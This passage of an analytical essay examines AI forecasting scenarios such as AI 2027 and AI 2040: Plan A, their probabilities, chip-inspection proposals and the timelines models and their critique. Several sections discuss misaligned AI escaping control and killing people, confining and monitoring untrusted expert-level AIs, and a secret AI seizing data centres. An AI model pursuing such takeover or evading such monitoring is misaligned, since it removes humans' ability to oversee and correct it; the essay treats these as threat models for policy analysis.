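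Some of the technical steps do make others more likely. For example, if AI becomes better than the best human researchers, it would be surprising if research didn't speed up at all, so a probability near 95% may be fair. That figure is harder to justify for the size of the speed-up, because experiments still need computing power and time. It looks far too high for the political steps. Even if every earlier step were certain, a committee vote with even odds would halve the probability of the "race" ending.

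The chain as a whole therefore looks much less likely than 60%. The probability of the story exactly as written, with its dates, protests and stock prices, is far below even 11%. Any story with so many details would be similarly unlikely, so this doesn't show that *AI 2027* is a bad one.

### A family of similar futures

A defender of the scenario can reply that readers should treat it as one example of many possible futures that differ in their details but end in much the same way. If 200 versions of a story each have a 0.1% chance of happening, and no two can happen together, there is a 20% chance that one of them will.

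The reply is sound, but only if the details can change without affecting the conclusion. In the race ending, people compete to build powerful AI, fail to control it, and die. The table below changes one element at a time.

| Change to the story | Does the ending still follow? |
|---|---|
| AI automates research in 2032 instead of 2027 | Yes, if governments and companies use the extra years badly |
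| China never steals Agent-2 | Yes, if another American company is close behind |
| The AI kills people with something other than biological weapons | Yes |
| AI makes research three times faster and no more | Probably not, since people would have much longer to notice problems |
| The models continue to reason in mostly honest English | Probably not, since researchers could spot misalignment sooner |
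| Humans have other powerful AIs to defend them | Not without further assumptions |
| Agent-4 wants what its developers want | No, though the people who control it might still abuse their power |

The theft takes up much of the plot, but the story could reach the same ending without it. That ending requires OpenBrain to have a close competitor, but the competitor doesn't have to be Chinese. The change in how the models reason gets much less space but matters more to the outcome.

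The family still rests on at least four conditions. AI has to speed up research enormously, it has to be misaligned, humans have to lack the means to detect or resist this in time, and competition has to stop them from slowing down. A reader who gives each condition an 80% chance, given the others, should give the family about a 41% chance, which falls to about 6% if each condition has a 50% chance. The reply answers objections to minor details, but informed people disagree most about the conditions that remain.

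The date a scenario gives for AGI may matter more than Sarma and colleagues suggest. They argue that the difference between 2027 and 2030 has little practical consequence for decision-makers, who should respond to the general shift towards earlier dates. But they also warn that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready if AGI arrives within a few years. Three more years could give a government time to hire AI evaluators and put them to work.

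Supporters also need to say in advance which futures belong to the family. Otherwise, they could count almost any AI disaster as a success for *AI 2027*, and critics could count any wrong date as a failure.

### What sets leave out

The conjunction problem also applies to a set of scenarios. Slow Burn includes a market correction in 2028, populist parties that campaign against AI, and young people who depend on AI companions. Six uncertainties scored from 1 to 5 have 15,625 possible combinations, and the British set describes five. Each narrative is about as unlikely as any other detailed story. The set avoids the objection only because its authors don't claim that any of the five will happen.

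Without likelihoods, readers can't tell from a set of scenarios whether to fund a policy that helps in only one of them. Suppose a programme costs £1 billion and would prevent £10 billion of damage in Take-Off, but would do nothing in the other four scenarios. The programme is worth funding only if the chance of Take-Off is above 10%. The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside the scope of its work, arguing that more data or calculation can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted readers to take each future seriously and think about the decisions that lead to it.

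Both have a point, since officials who saw "5%" next to a scenario might never read it. And some policies, such as hiring people who can test AI systems, need no probabilities because they help in every scenario. But the Treasury can't fund everything that would help in at least one scenario, so someone will have to decide how likely Take-Off is. If the set doesn't give probabilities, readers may infer them from the number of scenarios of each kind. Two of the five British scenarios have slow progress, two have continued progress and one has a take-off, which readers could easily mistake for odds of 40%, 40% and 20%.

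The choice of axes can also hide important distinctions. The British "security" axis combines the danger of AI escaping human control with the danger of criminals or hostile states misusing obedient AI. A country might solve one and not the other, and the remedies are quite different. The Centre for Future Generations asks about the two dangers separately. The two teams also disagree about whether job losses belong among the main uncertainties. The Centre treats them as a consequence of more autonomous AI, while the British office gave them their own axis in 2026.

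The Centre also dropped the security of AI companies from its core list because it expected theft to matter mainly by spreading powerful models or helping China catch up. This reasonably shortens the list, but it leaves out theft, which drives much of the plot in *AI 2027*.

The Government Office for Science admits that its scenarios generally assume people will use AI more as it becomes more capable, though laws or public distrust could prevent this. It adds that trust could be among the most important influences on adoption, especially if distrust leads governments to intervene. Because the scenarios leave out the UK government's own response, they can't show how such an intervention would unfold in Britain.

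### The gaps RAND found

Probabilities would make these sets more useful only if the probabilities were reliable. The 2026 RAND review by Sarma and colleagues gives several reasons to doubt that they would be, including that nobody can check forecasts of AGI until it arrives. Past forecasts also have a poor record. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier ones that had already failed.

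Forecasters have track records on shorter-term questions, but these may not carry over to longer-term ones. The review also describes an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, including one in mathematics. Averaging many opinions can't remove an error that most forecasters share.

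Tests of AI models become less informative over time. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. Leading models then all scored near the top, so the test could no longer distinguish them well. Some models may also have seen the questions in training. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing option correctly 57% of the time.

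Sarma and colleagues are just as concerned about the models that forecasters use to calculate dates. A single person or small team usually builds each one, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or find errors. In climate science, competing research groups do this routinely. The review rates growth in computing power as a highly robust signal, and specific dates for AGI and estimates of economic impact as weak ones.

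It covers scenario writing in less depth, mainly in a short section of an appendix. It also largely assumes that investment and progress will continue, and does not develop a future in which they stall. The British office and the Centre for Future Generations both wrote such a future. An advantage of their method is that a team has to fill in the slow end of an axis even if it seems unlikely or dull.

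The review's remedies would help both kinds of scenario. It recommends dedicated teams to construct futures in which a leading forecast fails, regular tournaments on questions that will resolve within six to 24 months, and conditional questions, such as how the outlook would change under a different policy. Forecasters could apply the same approach to a set of scenarios at the points where the stories divide. For Plateau, they could estimate the chance that a freely available model will match the best commercial one within a year, and the chance that someone will then break its safeguards. These estimates would not give a probability for the whole story, but readers could check them before 2030 and see which ending was becoming more likely.

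## Scenarios written to test a policy

Officials usually test a policy by asking how it would fare in each of a set of finished scenarios. The AI Futures Project also asks anyone who proposes a policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, a test the group introduced as "scenario scrutiny" in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. It expects many writers to get stuck, and the place where they do shows where the policy is weak.

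The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone is already doing what best serves their interests, given what the others are doing. For example, if two countries in the story sign a treaty and neither looks for a way to cheat, the writer has probably assumed too much goodwill.

One of the group's examples is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause. Suppose Congress passes it in 2026, and the events of *AI 2027* then follow. OpenBrain still has to choose between using Agent-4, which may be misaligned, and losing its lead to DeepCent. The law may have kept some risky products off the market earlier, but it has little effect on this choice. Nobody has a claim against the company because no customer has used Agent-4, and if Agent-4 takes over, the courts may not survive to hear later claims.

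A supporter of the law could reply that they are more worried about criminals misusing AI. The courts would survive a disaster of that kind, so the threat of damages could make companies more careful. They could also reply that the law is only one part of a larger package. The group accepts both replies. It suggests that supporters of a modest policy find a scenario in which the policy does matter, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to change their original expectations to reach it. This is sensible, because a policy that fails in *AI 2027* has failed only under that scenario's assumptions.

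### The rule behind Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the group's attempt to test its own proposal. The Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists six authors: Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean (who also wrote *AI 2027*), Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt.

The scenario stipulates that the United States chooses wisely, so its president can offer China inspections that a real president might refuse. Every other country has to behave believably, so China's leaders can't accept unless the deal serves them, and the scenario has to assume that they will cheat if they can.

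Believable behaviour isn't always self-interested, though. A reader of the scenario scrutiny post objected that pride and whim drive some national leaders, so a public insult could change a country's policy even if its interests stayed the same. The post allows for this in a footnote, but it calls for an explanation whenever anyone in the story acts against their own interests.

### The crisis and the offer to China

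In the story, AI in 2027 and 2028 is more capable than today's but not fundamentally different, and programmers still supervise it. (Kokotajlo expects actual progress to be somewhat faster.) AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 election. A series of alarming advances then convinces the government that it is losing control of events, but analysts warn that China will take the lead if the United States slows down alone.

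In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo describes five options open to the president.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Lets the companies race through an intelligence explosion |
| C | Slows down by a few months at most, so that it stays ahead of China |
| B | Slows down, and also sabotages Chinese AI |
| A | Agrees with China to keep developing AI under shared limits |
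| S | Agrees with other countries to shut down the development of more advanced AI |

Each alternative has its own short story. In the stories for Plans D, C and B, the United States also negotiates with China, but the talks fail because it won't let China verify American compliance, which Plan A allows.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains why the authors expect China to accept. China's leaders share many of the Americans' worries, including social disruption and possible human extinction. They are also losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement for them.

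A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that this argument treats China as a single person. The deal would make ordinary Chinese people much richer, but it would reduce the power of Xi Jinping and his inner circle, who would have to approve it. Another commenter replied that the leaders could lose power altogether, or even their lives, if they lost the race, but also thought that the leaders currently see AI as just another important economic and military technology. If they still see it that way in 2029, they may not fear losing enough to let in foreign inspectors. The deal therefore requires leaders in both Beijing and Washington to change their minds, and the scenario can only assume that those in Washington will.

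### Finding the chips

Neither side has to trust the other. According to Alexander, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate all the existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones, because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. Most existing chips are in enormous data centres that would be very hard to hide, and sales records can help inspectors trace the rest. Alexander reports that the authors expect inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips.

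The inspectors also need equipment to check what the chips are doing without relying on the owner's word. Alexander thinks engineers would need one or two years to get it ready, so the authors added a crash programme for it earlier in the story. Kokotajlo's interviewers estimated that the equipment would cost less than $10 billion initially and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

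### A limit that rises

From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek train more capable models in the inspected data centres. Both governments limit the models' capabilities and raise the limit together. The companies still compete for customers, whose conversations stay private, but they must publish nearly everything about their research. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that this openness would expose unsafe practices and let other companies and countries catch up, so that no single company or government would control all the best AIs.

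In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause AI development when their AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. The plan doesn't assume that these AIs are trustworthy, so it relies mainly on confining and closely monitoring them. Vast numbers of them then work on making more powerful AI safe.

During the pause, the economy changes so much that only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Everyone receives a "citizen's dividend", which Alexander puts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for a steep fall in prices. These figures depend on the scenario's model of an economy run by AIs and robots, which is much harder to check than the number of chips in a data centre.

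Growth this fast could also start a new race. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would increase about ninefold in a decade. The governments in the story therefore restrict AI-driven growth to monitored zones and limit it to one doubling a year. Someone who had written only "share the benefits of AI" might never have noticed this problem.

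Around 2040, when people are very confident that the AIs are safe, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make everyday policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, instead of in 2030. Alexander admits that the authors chose this timing for "narrative flow", and he does not treat the 2040 in the title as a deadline. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, he would give them that long.

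### How long a delay could last

The two countries can't safely wait until 2100 from the start, partly because inspectors miss 1.5% of chips. China, for example, could hide that share of its chips and secretly build a superintelligence with them. Alexander reports that the authors expect this to take more than a decade.

A reader asked why it would take so long, given that the story's AI companies were only about a year from superintelligence when they stopped. One of the authors replied in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread that the secret project would have computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The world as a whole would have had about 200 million at the start of 2029, with about half doing AI research. (The 500,000 matches the 1.5% if China owns about a sixth of the world's chips.)

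The secret project would therefore have about one two-hundredth of the computing power that AI research had before the deal. If progress depended on computing power alone, the project would need about 200 years to do one year's work. It could go much faster, because its researchers could read everything the open projects publish.

The more chips inspectors miss, the less time the open projects have to solve the safety problems. If inspectors found 97% of chips instead of 98.5%, the secret project could have twice as many. Nobody has tried a search like this, so the 98.5% figure is an estimate, and the estimated safe delay of about a decade depends on it.

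The authors expect better detection to ease this limit, and by 2040 in the story both sides are confident that no secret project exists. In the thread, they give AI-designed lie detectors as one reason. One author puts the chance of inventing them during the pause at about two in three, and says that the case for Plan A doesn't depend on them. The authors think someone would probably discover a project of this size anyway, though they are less sure of it without the lie detectors.

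Alexander considers the collapse of the deal an even greater risk than cheating. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If Plan A collapsed, the chips made in the meantime could let the race resume with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power.

The paper therefore proposes that each country be able to destroy the other's new chips. Each could hold a kill switch for the other's chips, or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. Destroying a data centre in either place would be less likely to start a war than bombing one in Texas.

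The rule about other countries is hardest to follow here. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which the chip industry depends on, would also demand something in return for taking part. When a reader doubted that Mongolia had enough electricity, a co-author of the plan replied that the new data centres would come with new power stations. That addresses the electricity supply, but Mongolians might still refuse to host data centres that would be targets for attack.

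### Could better algorithms get around the controls?

Controlling chips works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Alexander's site, estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. No government could use that many in secret. But if better algorithms cut the computing power needed by a factor of 100, the figure would fall to 0.05–0.1%, and a single large data centre that inspectors had missed would be much more dangerous.

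One critic in the discussion thread wanted to restrict what AI researchers may tell one another. The authors instead want research published openly. They expect companies to spend less on new algorithms if competitors can copy them immediately, and they would rather have progress come from extra chips, which governments can destroy if the deal fails. One of them added that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. But publication alone may not slow research enough, since academics compete to publish. A commenter whose podcast had interviewed Dean reported that he now accepts that the slowdown has to come mostly from regulation.

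Another reader tested that regulation with their own story. In it, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method, and a lenient regulator approves it. Academics notice that the company's AI seems slightly smarter and write to the American agency in charge. The agency has 200 employees, 50 of whom joined over worries that an ocean data centre was harming fish. By the time the agency has spoken to the Indian regulator, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it.

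The reader concluded that governments could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most, but was much more confident that they could control chips and factories. The factor of two is a guess. The story is still a good use of scenario scrutiny, because it takes a rule that sounds simple, "ban dangerous algorithms", and describes what happens in the offices that would have to enforce it. It also includes the sort of ordinary incompetence that Plan A assumes the United States will avoid.

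### Would a complete halt be better?

Some critics think the plan doesn't slow AI down enough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, researchers at MIRI, propose an international agreement led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances until development could continue safely. People could keep using today's safe applications. The proposal is close to Plan S, which Plan A says "might even be better" than its own approach.

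They chose Plan A mainly because they expect any agreement to break down eventually. If the world spent 20 years under a shutdown and learned little about AI safety, it would come out of the shutdown back where it started, or possibly worse off if factories had kept making better chips. Under Plan A, people would at least have had years of help from expert-level AIs.

One reader proposed getting around this by dismantling the chip industry as well. Governments would destroy many existing chips, the most advanced factories, and the machines used to equip them. If the agreement then failed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AIs would take 10 to 20 years, giving governments time to negotiate again.

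One author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more if nobody else had advanced AI. The reader replied that spies would probably find the project, and that its chips might wear out after about five years with no replacements. A secret AI might also be more dangerous under Plan A, because it could try to take over the enormous data centres and robot factories that the plan allows.

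The choice between Plan A and a complete halt depends on whether a decade of expert-level AI would make people safer. If those AIs produce reliable safety research, Plan A uses the time better. If people can't confine them, or can't tell good research from bad, a complete halt is better even if it doesn't last. Depicting successful research in a scenario doesn't make that success more likely.

### What if progress stalls?

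Plan A also depends on AI becoming dangerous soon. Another reader pointed out that investors might lose patience, electricity and chips might run short, and robots might take much longer to master physical work. The authors agree that funding could collapse but don't expect it to, because they think companies are close to automating AI research. They say shortages already slow growth, but not enough to change the scenario.

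Alexander answers that if AI brings only a few useful inventions in the 2040s, "none of this really matters one way or the other". But the deal would still matter, because the governments would already have forced companies to publish valuable secrets and move their chips. A commenter also noted that the deal begins with a temporary shutdown, which could crash the stock market. The rising limit, though, would do very little harm if nobody could reach it. The greatest waste would come at the beginning, so a president would need strong evidence that an intelligence explosion is close before making the offer.

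### Who would adopt it?

The most common political objection is that the scenarios assume the political will to act. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies, and pointed out that it could use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry. Voters who dislike the companies might welcome a takeover.

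Plan A doesn't claim that politicians are ready. Alexander defends it by arguing that a crisis can make drastic policies possible very quickly, so someone should have a plan prepared. That is a good reason to write Plan A, but a government in a crisis may prefer a simpler plan, such as a takeover or a ban on new data centres.

Kokotajlo has already changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing the Americans would slow them too. In the story, analysts tell the president almost the opposite. If Kokotajlo is right, a president could start before reaching an agreement with China, though a ten-year delay would probably still require one.

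### What a successful story proves

The group compares a policy story to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid. A client would be foolish to hire a firm that can't produce one, but a good blueprint doesn't mean the firm should get the contract. By this standard, Plan A is useful because it shows that the main parts of a slowdown can fit together. In the plan, inspections make the shared limit enforceable, the limit gives safety research more time, and the estimate of hidden chips shows roughly how much time there is.

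The scenario doesn't show that anyone will adopt the plan. The paper warns against proposals in which someone ignores their own incentives for no apparent reason, but it doesn't apply this test to the United States. That is understandable, since a scenario meant to advise a government has to show the government taking the advice. But the president in the story needs the cooperation of Congress, the companies and the voters, who all have their own interests.

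The story also doesn't show that the plan would work. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A. Since the authors put the chance of adoption at 5–20%, the chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe is about 4–17%. Kokotajlo still prefers Plan A because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Readers can test that claim only by examining the alternatives in as much detail, but the stories for Plans B, C, D and S are much shorter.

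The group could test the assumption about the United States more directly in one of its tabletop exercises. It could start the exercise on the day the president makes the offer to China, and give the American roles to people who want to win the next election, protect their company's secrets or keep their jobs.

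## How the dates are justified

Like most arguments from AI scenarios, the case for Plan A depends on a date, because the plan would be a serious mistake if an intelligence explosion were decades away. *AI 2027* takes the date in its title from the single year its authors thought most likely, but a median forecast can be much later than the most likely year.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 11% in 2029, and spreads the other 49% over later years, with no more than 9% on any of them. The modal year, meaning the most likely single year, is 2027. The median year is 2029, because the cumulative chance is 40% by the end of 2028 and 51% by the end of 2029. The forecaster also gives a 74% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2027. Forecasts of AGI often have this lopsided shape, since it can't arrive before today but could be a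 century away.

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By November 2025, Kokotajlo's had moved to about 2030. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complains that the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode (the most likely year) with a newer median. The complaint is fair, though the group concedes that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. The launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", which is closer to what the forecasters believed than the 2027 in the title.

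### Counting factors of ten

Ten months earlier, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* had reached 2027 by a simpler method. He counted tenfold increases in the resources behind AI models. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing roughly threefold a year, or tenfold about every two years. Better algorithms added about as much again, where a method that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power counts as a tenfold increase in hardware. Hardware and algorithms together give "effective compute". Aschenbrenner also expected gains from "unhobbling", his term for getting more use out of a model by, for example, letting it reason before it answers or giving it tools.

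In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4 in 2023 had 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2 in 2019. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expected another three to six orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with five as his best guess. He also expected "unhobbling", his term for changes that let models use more of their existing abilities, to turn chatbots into something like remote employees. He argued that another jump the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could produce models that do the work of AI researchers and engineers.

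Analysts can estimate the growth rates in this argument from chips, budgets and published models. The step from effective compute to human-level work is much weaker. Nobody has measured how much more effective compute it takes to get from a high-school student's level to an AI researcher's, and models don't acquire abilities in the order that children do. GPT-4, for example, did well on the bar exam but couldn't be relied on to do an afternoon's office work unsupervised.

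A reader who accepts every growth rate but thinks AI research needs eight more factors of ten instead of five would get a date around 2030. If it needs twelve, the date could be much later, because Aschenbrenner expected growth to slow once companies could no longer keep multiplying their spending.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

*AI 2027* replaces the school ages with measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level. This length is the model's time horizon. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and about an hour at 50%. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three and a half months since the start of 2024, though the faster figure was based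 on only a few models.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) extended this trend to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. A company with such an AI could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The forecast assumes that no war, pandemic, regulation or serious supply problem interferes.

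Jurkovic and Lifland then had to decide how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work. Lifland estimated that about six months would be enough on real projects, but because METR's tasks are tidier, he chose ten years on METR's scale. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

The two forecasters started from a doubling time of 4.5 months and added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough. They then shortened the wait, assuming that AI would speed up AI research. They ran the calculation many times by computer, drawing each uncertain number from a range. The median result was 2027 for both forecasters.

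### Adding up the gaps

Their other method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with RE-Bench, a METR test of realistic AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would reach a score of 1.5, which they took to be about the level of the best human. They then listed the abilities an AI with that score would still lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, each would take. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates.

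| Remaining gap (median, in months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Working in large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests and feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Running several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning the specialised work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
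| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch was the most optimistic about long tasks, but it expected AI to take three to six times as long to learn to work without feedback. That gap matters because engineers at AI companies seldom get tasks with the tests already written.

Once help from AI was taken into account, this method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Each forecaster then adjusted for politics, the economy and other factors the models leave out, arriving at 2030, 2028 and 2033. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz called the other forecasts "excellently done" but said his FutureSearch team disagreed about what building such a coder would take. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050, so the published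 forecast was far less definite than the scenario's plot.

### Why the shape of the curve matters most

Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling of time horizons would take less time than the one before, even if AI contributed nothing to research. In the simulations that assume this, each doubling is 10% shorter. If the first takes 4 months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24. The total can never exceed 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, however many doublings there are.

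| Number of doublings | Growth in the horizon | Time if every doubling takes 4 months | Time if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About a thousandfold | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | About a millionfold | 80 months | 35 months |
| 40 | About a trillionfold | 160 months | 39 months |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Never | 40 months |

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the forecast's figure, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take no more than 45 months. Counting from March 2025, that limit falls in December 2028. At 2,000 working hours a year, a horizon of 15 minutes needs about ten doublings to reach Jurkovic's month and a half and about 16 to reach Lifland's ten years, which is 80 times as long. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, Lifland's higher bar delays the superhuman coder by more than two years. If each takes 10% less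 time than the one before, the delay is less than eight months, so the disagreement about what the AI would have to do has little effect on the date.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave several reasons to expect the trend to accelerate. One was that it had already sped up in 2024. Another was an analogy with human work. Someone who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may require more. They admitted that this might not carry over to AI, which has so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

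### From coder to superintelligence

In AI 2027, nine months pass between a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence in December. The AI Futures Project justifies this speed in its *Takeoff Forecast*. For each milestone, it estimates how long human researchers would take to get there from the previous one without extra computing power, then divides that time by the progress multiplier.

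The forecast estimates that if AI matched the best human researchers, humans working alone would need another 19 years to build a vastly better AI researcher. If AI multiplied the pace of research by 25, this would take about nine months. The forecast allows only about four months because the multiplier also rises towards 250 as the AI improves. Humans alone would need a further 95 years to reach superintelligence, but a multiplier of 250 would reduce this to less than five months.

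The division is easy to follow, but its inputs are guesses about research nobody has done. The 80% range for the 95-year estimate runs from 2.4 years to a million years. At the top of that range, the work would still take 500 years with a multiplier of 2,000, the forecast's figure for superintelligence. The takeoff forecast therefore shows that a very fast intelligence explosion is consistent with some reasonable-looking guesses, but it gives little reason to expect one.

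### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long examination of the timelines model and its code. titotal argued that the model gave poor grounds for thinking AGI was near, but did not claim that it was far away.

The main objection was to the accelerating curve, which reaches an infinite horizon on a date that depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% figure, however weak the AI is at the start. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulated dates still peaked in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The original model also treated the 10% figure as certain, even though it was among the numbers that most affected the result.

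Lifland agreed that the choice of curve was rather arbitrary. He still thought some acceleration was likely, especially at long horizons, because he expected the step from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks to be much easier than the step from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. His May revision had already let the 10% vary and, in some simulations, let the acceleration begin later. titotal found the delayed version no better supported. On the original settings, the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks. It is hard to see what would cause this, since hardware, data and staff could not change much in that time and the model counts AI's own contribution to research separately.

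titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. They matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one had gone to infinity and the other had reached a few months. This is the most damaging part of the critique. Lifland may be right that growth will accelerate, but the data can't show by how much, and the date depends on how much.

Lifland withdrew one of the forecast's arguments for acceleration, which turned out to be backwards. The argument was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, so progress was faster than release dates suggested. But if one model waits seven months for its release and a later one waits only a month, the companies finished them six months further apart than the release dates imply, so progress was slower than those dates suggest.

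The model's allowance for AI-assisted research also had problems. The model applied it in every simulation, so even those labelled "exponential" sped up over time. titotal ran the formula backwards and found that it made AI progress about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. Lifland accepted the point about the label. He had not yet studied the rest in depth, but thought the overall size of the speed-up was reasonable.

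In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed an error in the code for this part of the model. In their example, the AI halfway to a superhuman coder should have sped up research by a factor of 1.87, but the code used 3.06. The error had made the median about nine months earlier.

Another objection concerned the forecast's use of RE-Bench. Its write-up fits a curve to past scores and predicts that AI will reach 1.5 during 2026, but the simulations use a range of dates entered by each forecaster instead of that curve. The curve also assumes a maximum score of about 2. When titotal let the fit determine the maximum, the best fit showed AI already close to it. Lifland had a good answer to the point about the maximum, since reference solutions already scored 1 and AI could presumably match them. He also defended using judgement to adjust a fitted curve, but agreed that the write-up should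 have made the adjustment clear and that the method might be better without RE-Bench.

Finally, a graph that the authors shared widely as *AI 2027*'s prediction did not come from the model. Lifland compared it with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, found it unrepresentative, and apologised.

The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They still considered superhuman coders by the end of 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland's revised model still put the chance at roughly 25–40%, with medians of 2029 and 2030. In July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

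A disagreement about what to do when data are scarce underlies the individual errors. titotal would leave out whatever nobody can measure. Lifland replied that even a simple extension of METR's trend assumes that AI will never speed up its own development. He said he would rather publish his best guess about an important factor than set it to zero. That is a sensible way for a forecaster to form an opinion, but a model with many such guesses mostly records the forecaster's opinions and shouldn't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust the forecaster.

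### Which came first

Kokotajlo says he set AGI in 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario because that was his median in early 2024, which he based on various arguments and a crude early version of benchmarks and gaps. Lifland likewise said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The authors then worked on the story and the models side by side for months, changing each in light of the other. Many readers had assumed that the authors built the model first and wrote the story around its results.

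Early versions of the modelling moved Lifland's median forecast from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024, and the modelling helped move Kokotajlo's from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025. The authors considered moving the story a year later to match Kokotajlo's new median, but decided against it because the rewriting would have taken a lot of work and wouldn't have changed the story's implications. Kokotajlo says they would have rewritten it if the models had made 2027 look implausible.

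A model built this way can expose contradictions, such as a story in which AI improves faster than any reasonable reading of the trends allows. It also lets critics dispute specific numbers, as titotal did, which they could not do with a hunch. But it isn't independent evidence for the date, because the people who chose the uncertain numbers already had a date in mind. Lifland says he tried not to tune the numbers to fit his beliefs but probably did so to some extent unintentionally.

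The model also received much less scrutiny than the scenario. One author estimated that the model took about 5% as much effort, and thought that almost none of the reviewers of the later drafts had looked at it. None of those reviewers raised titotal's objections. The long list of reviewers is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the timelines forecast, although many readers took the forecast to be the scientific basis for the title.

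### The dates move later, then earlier

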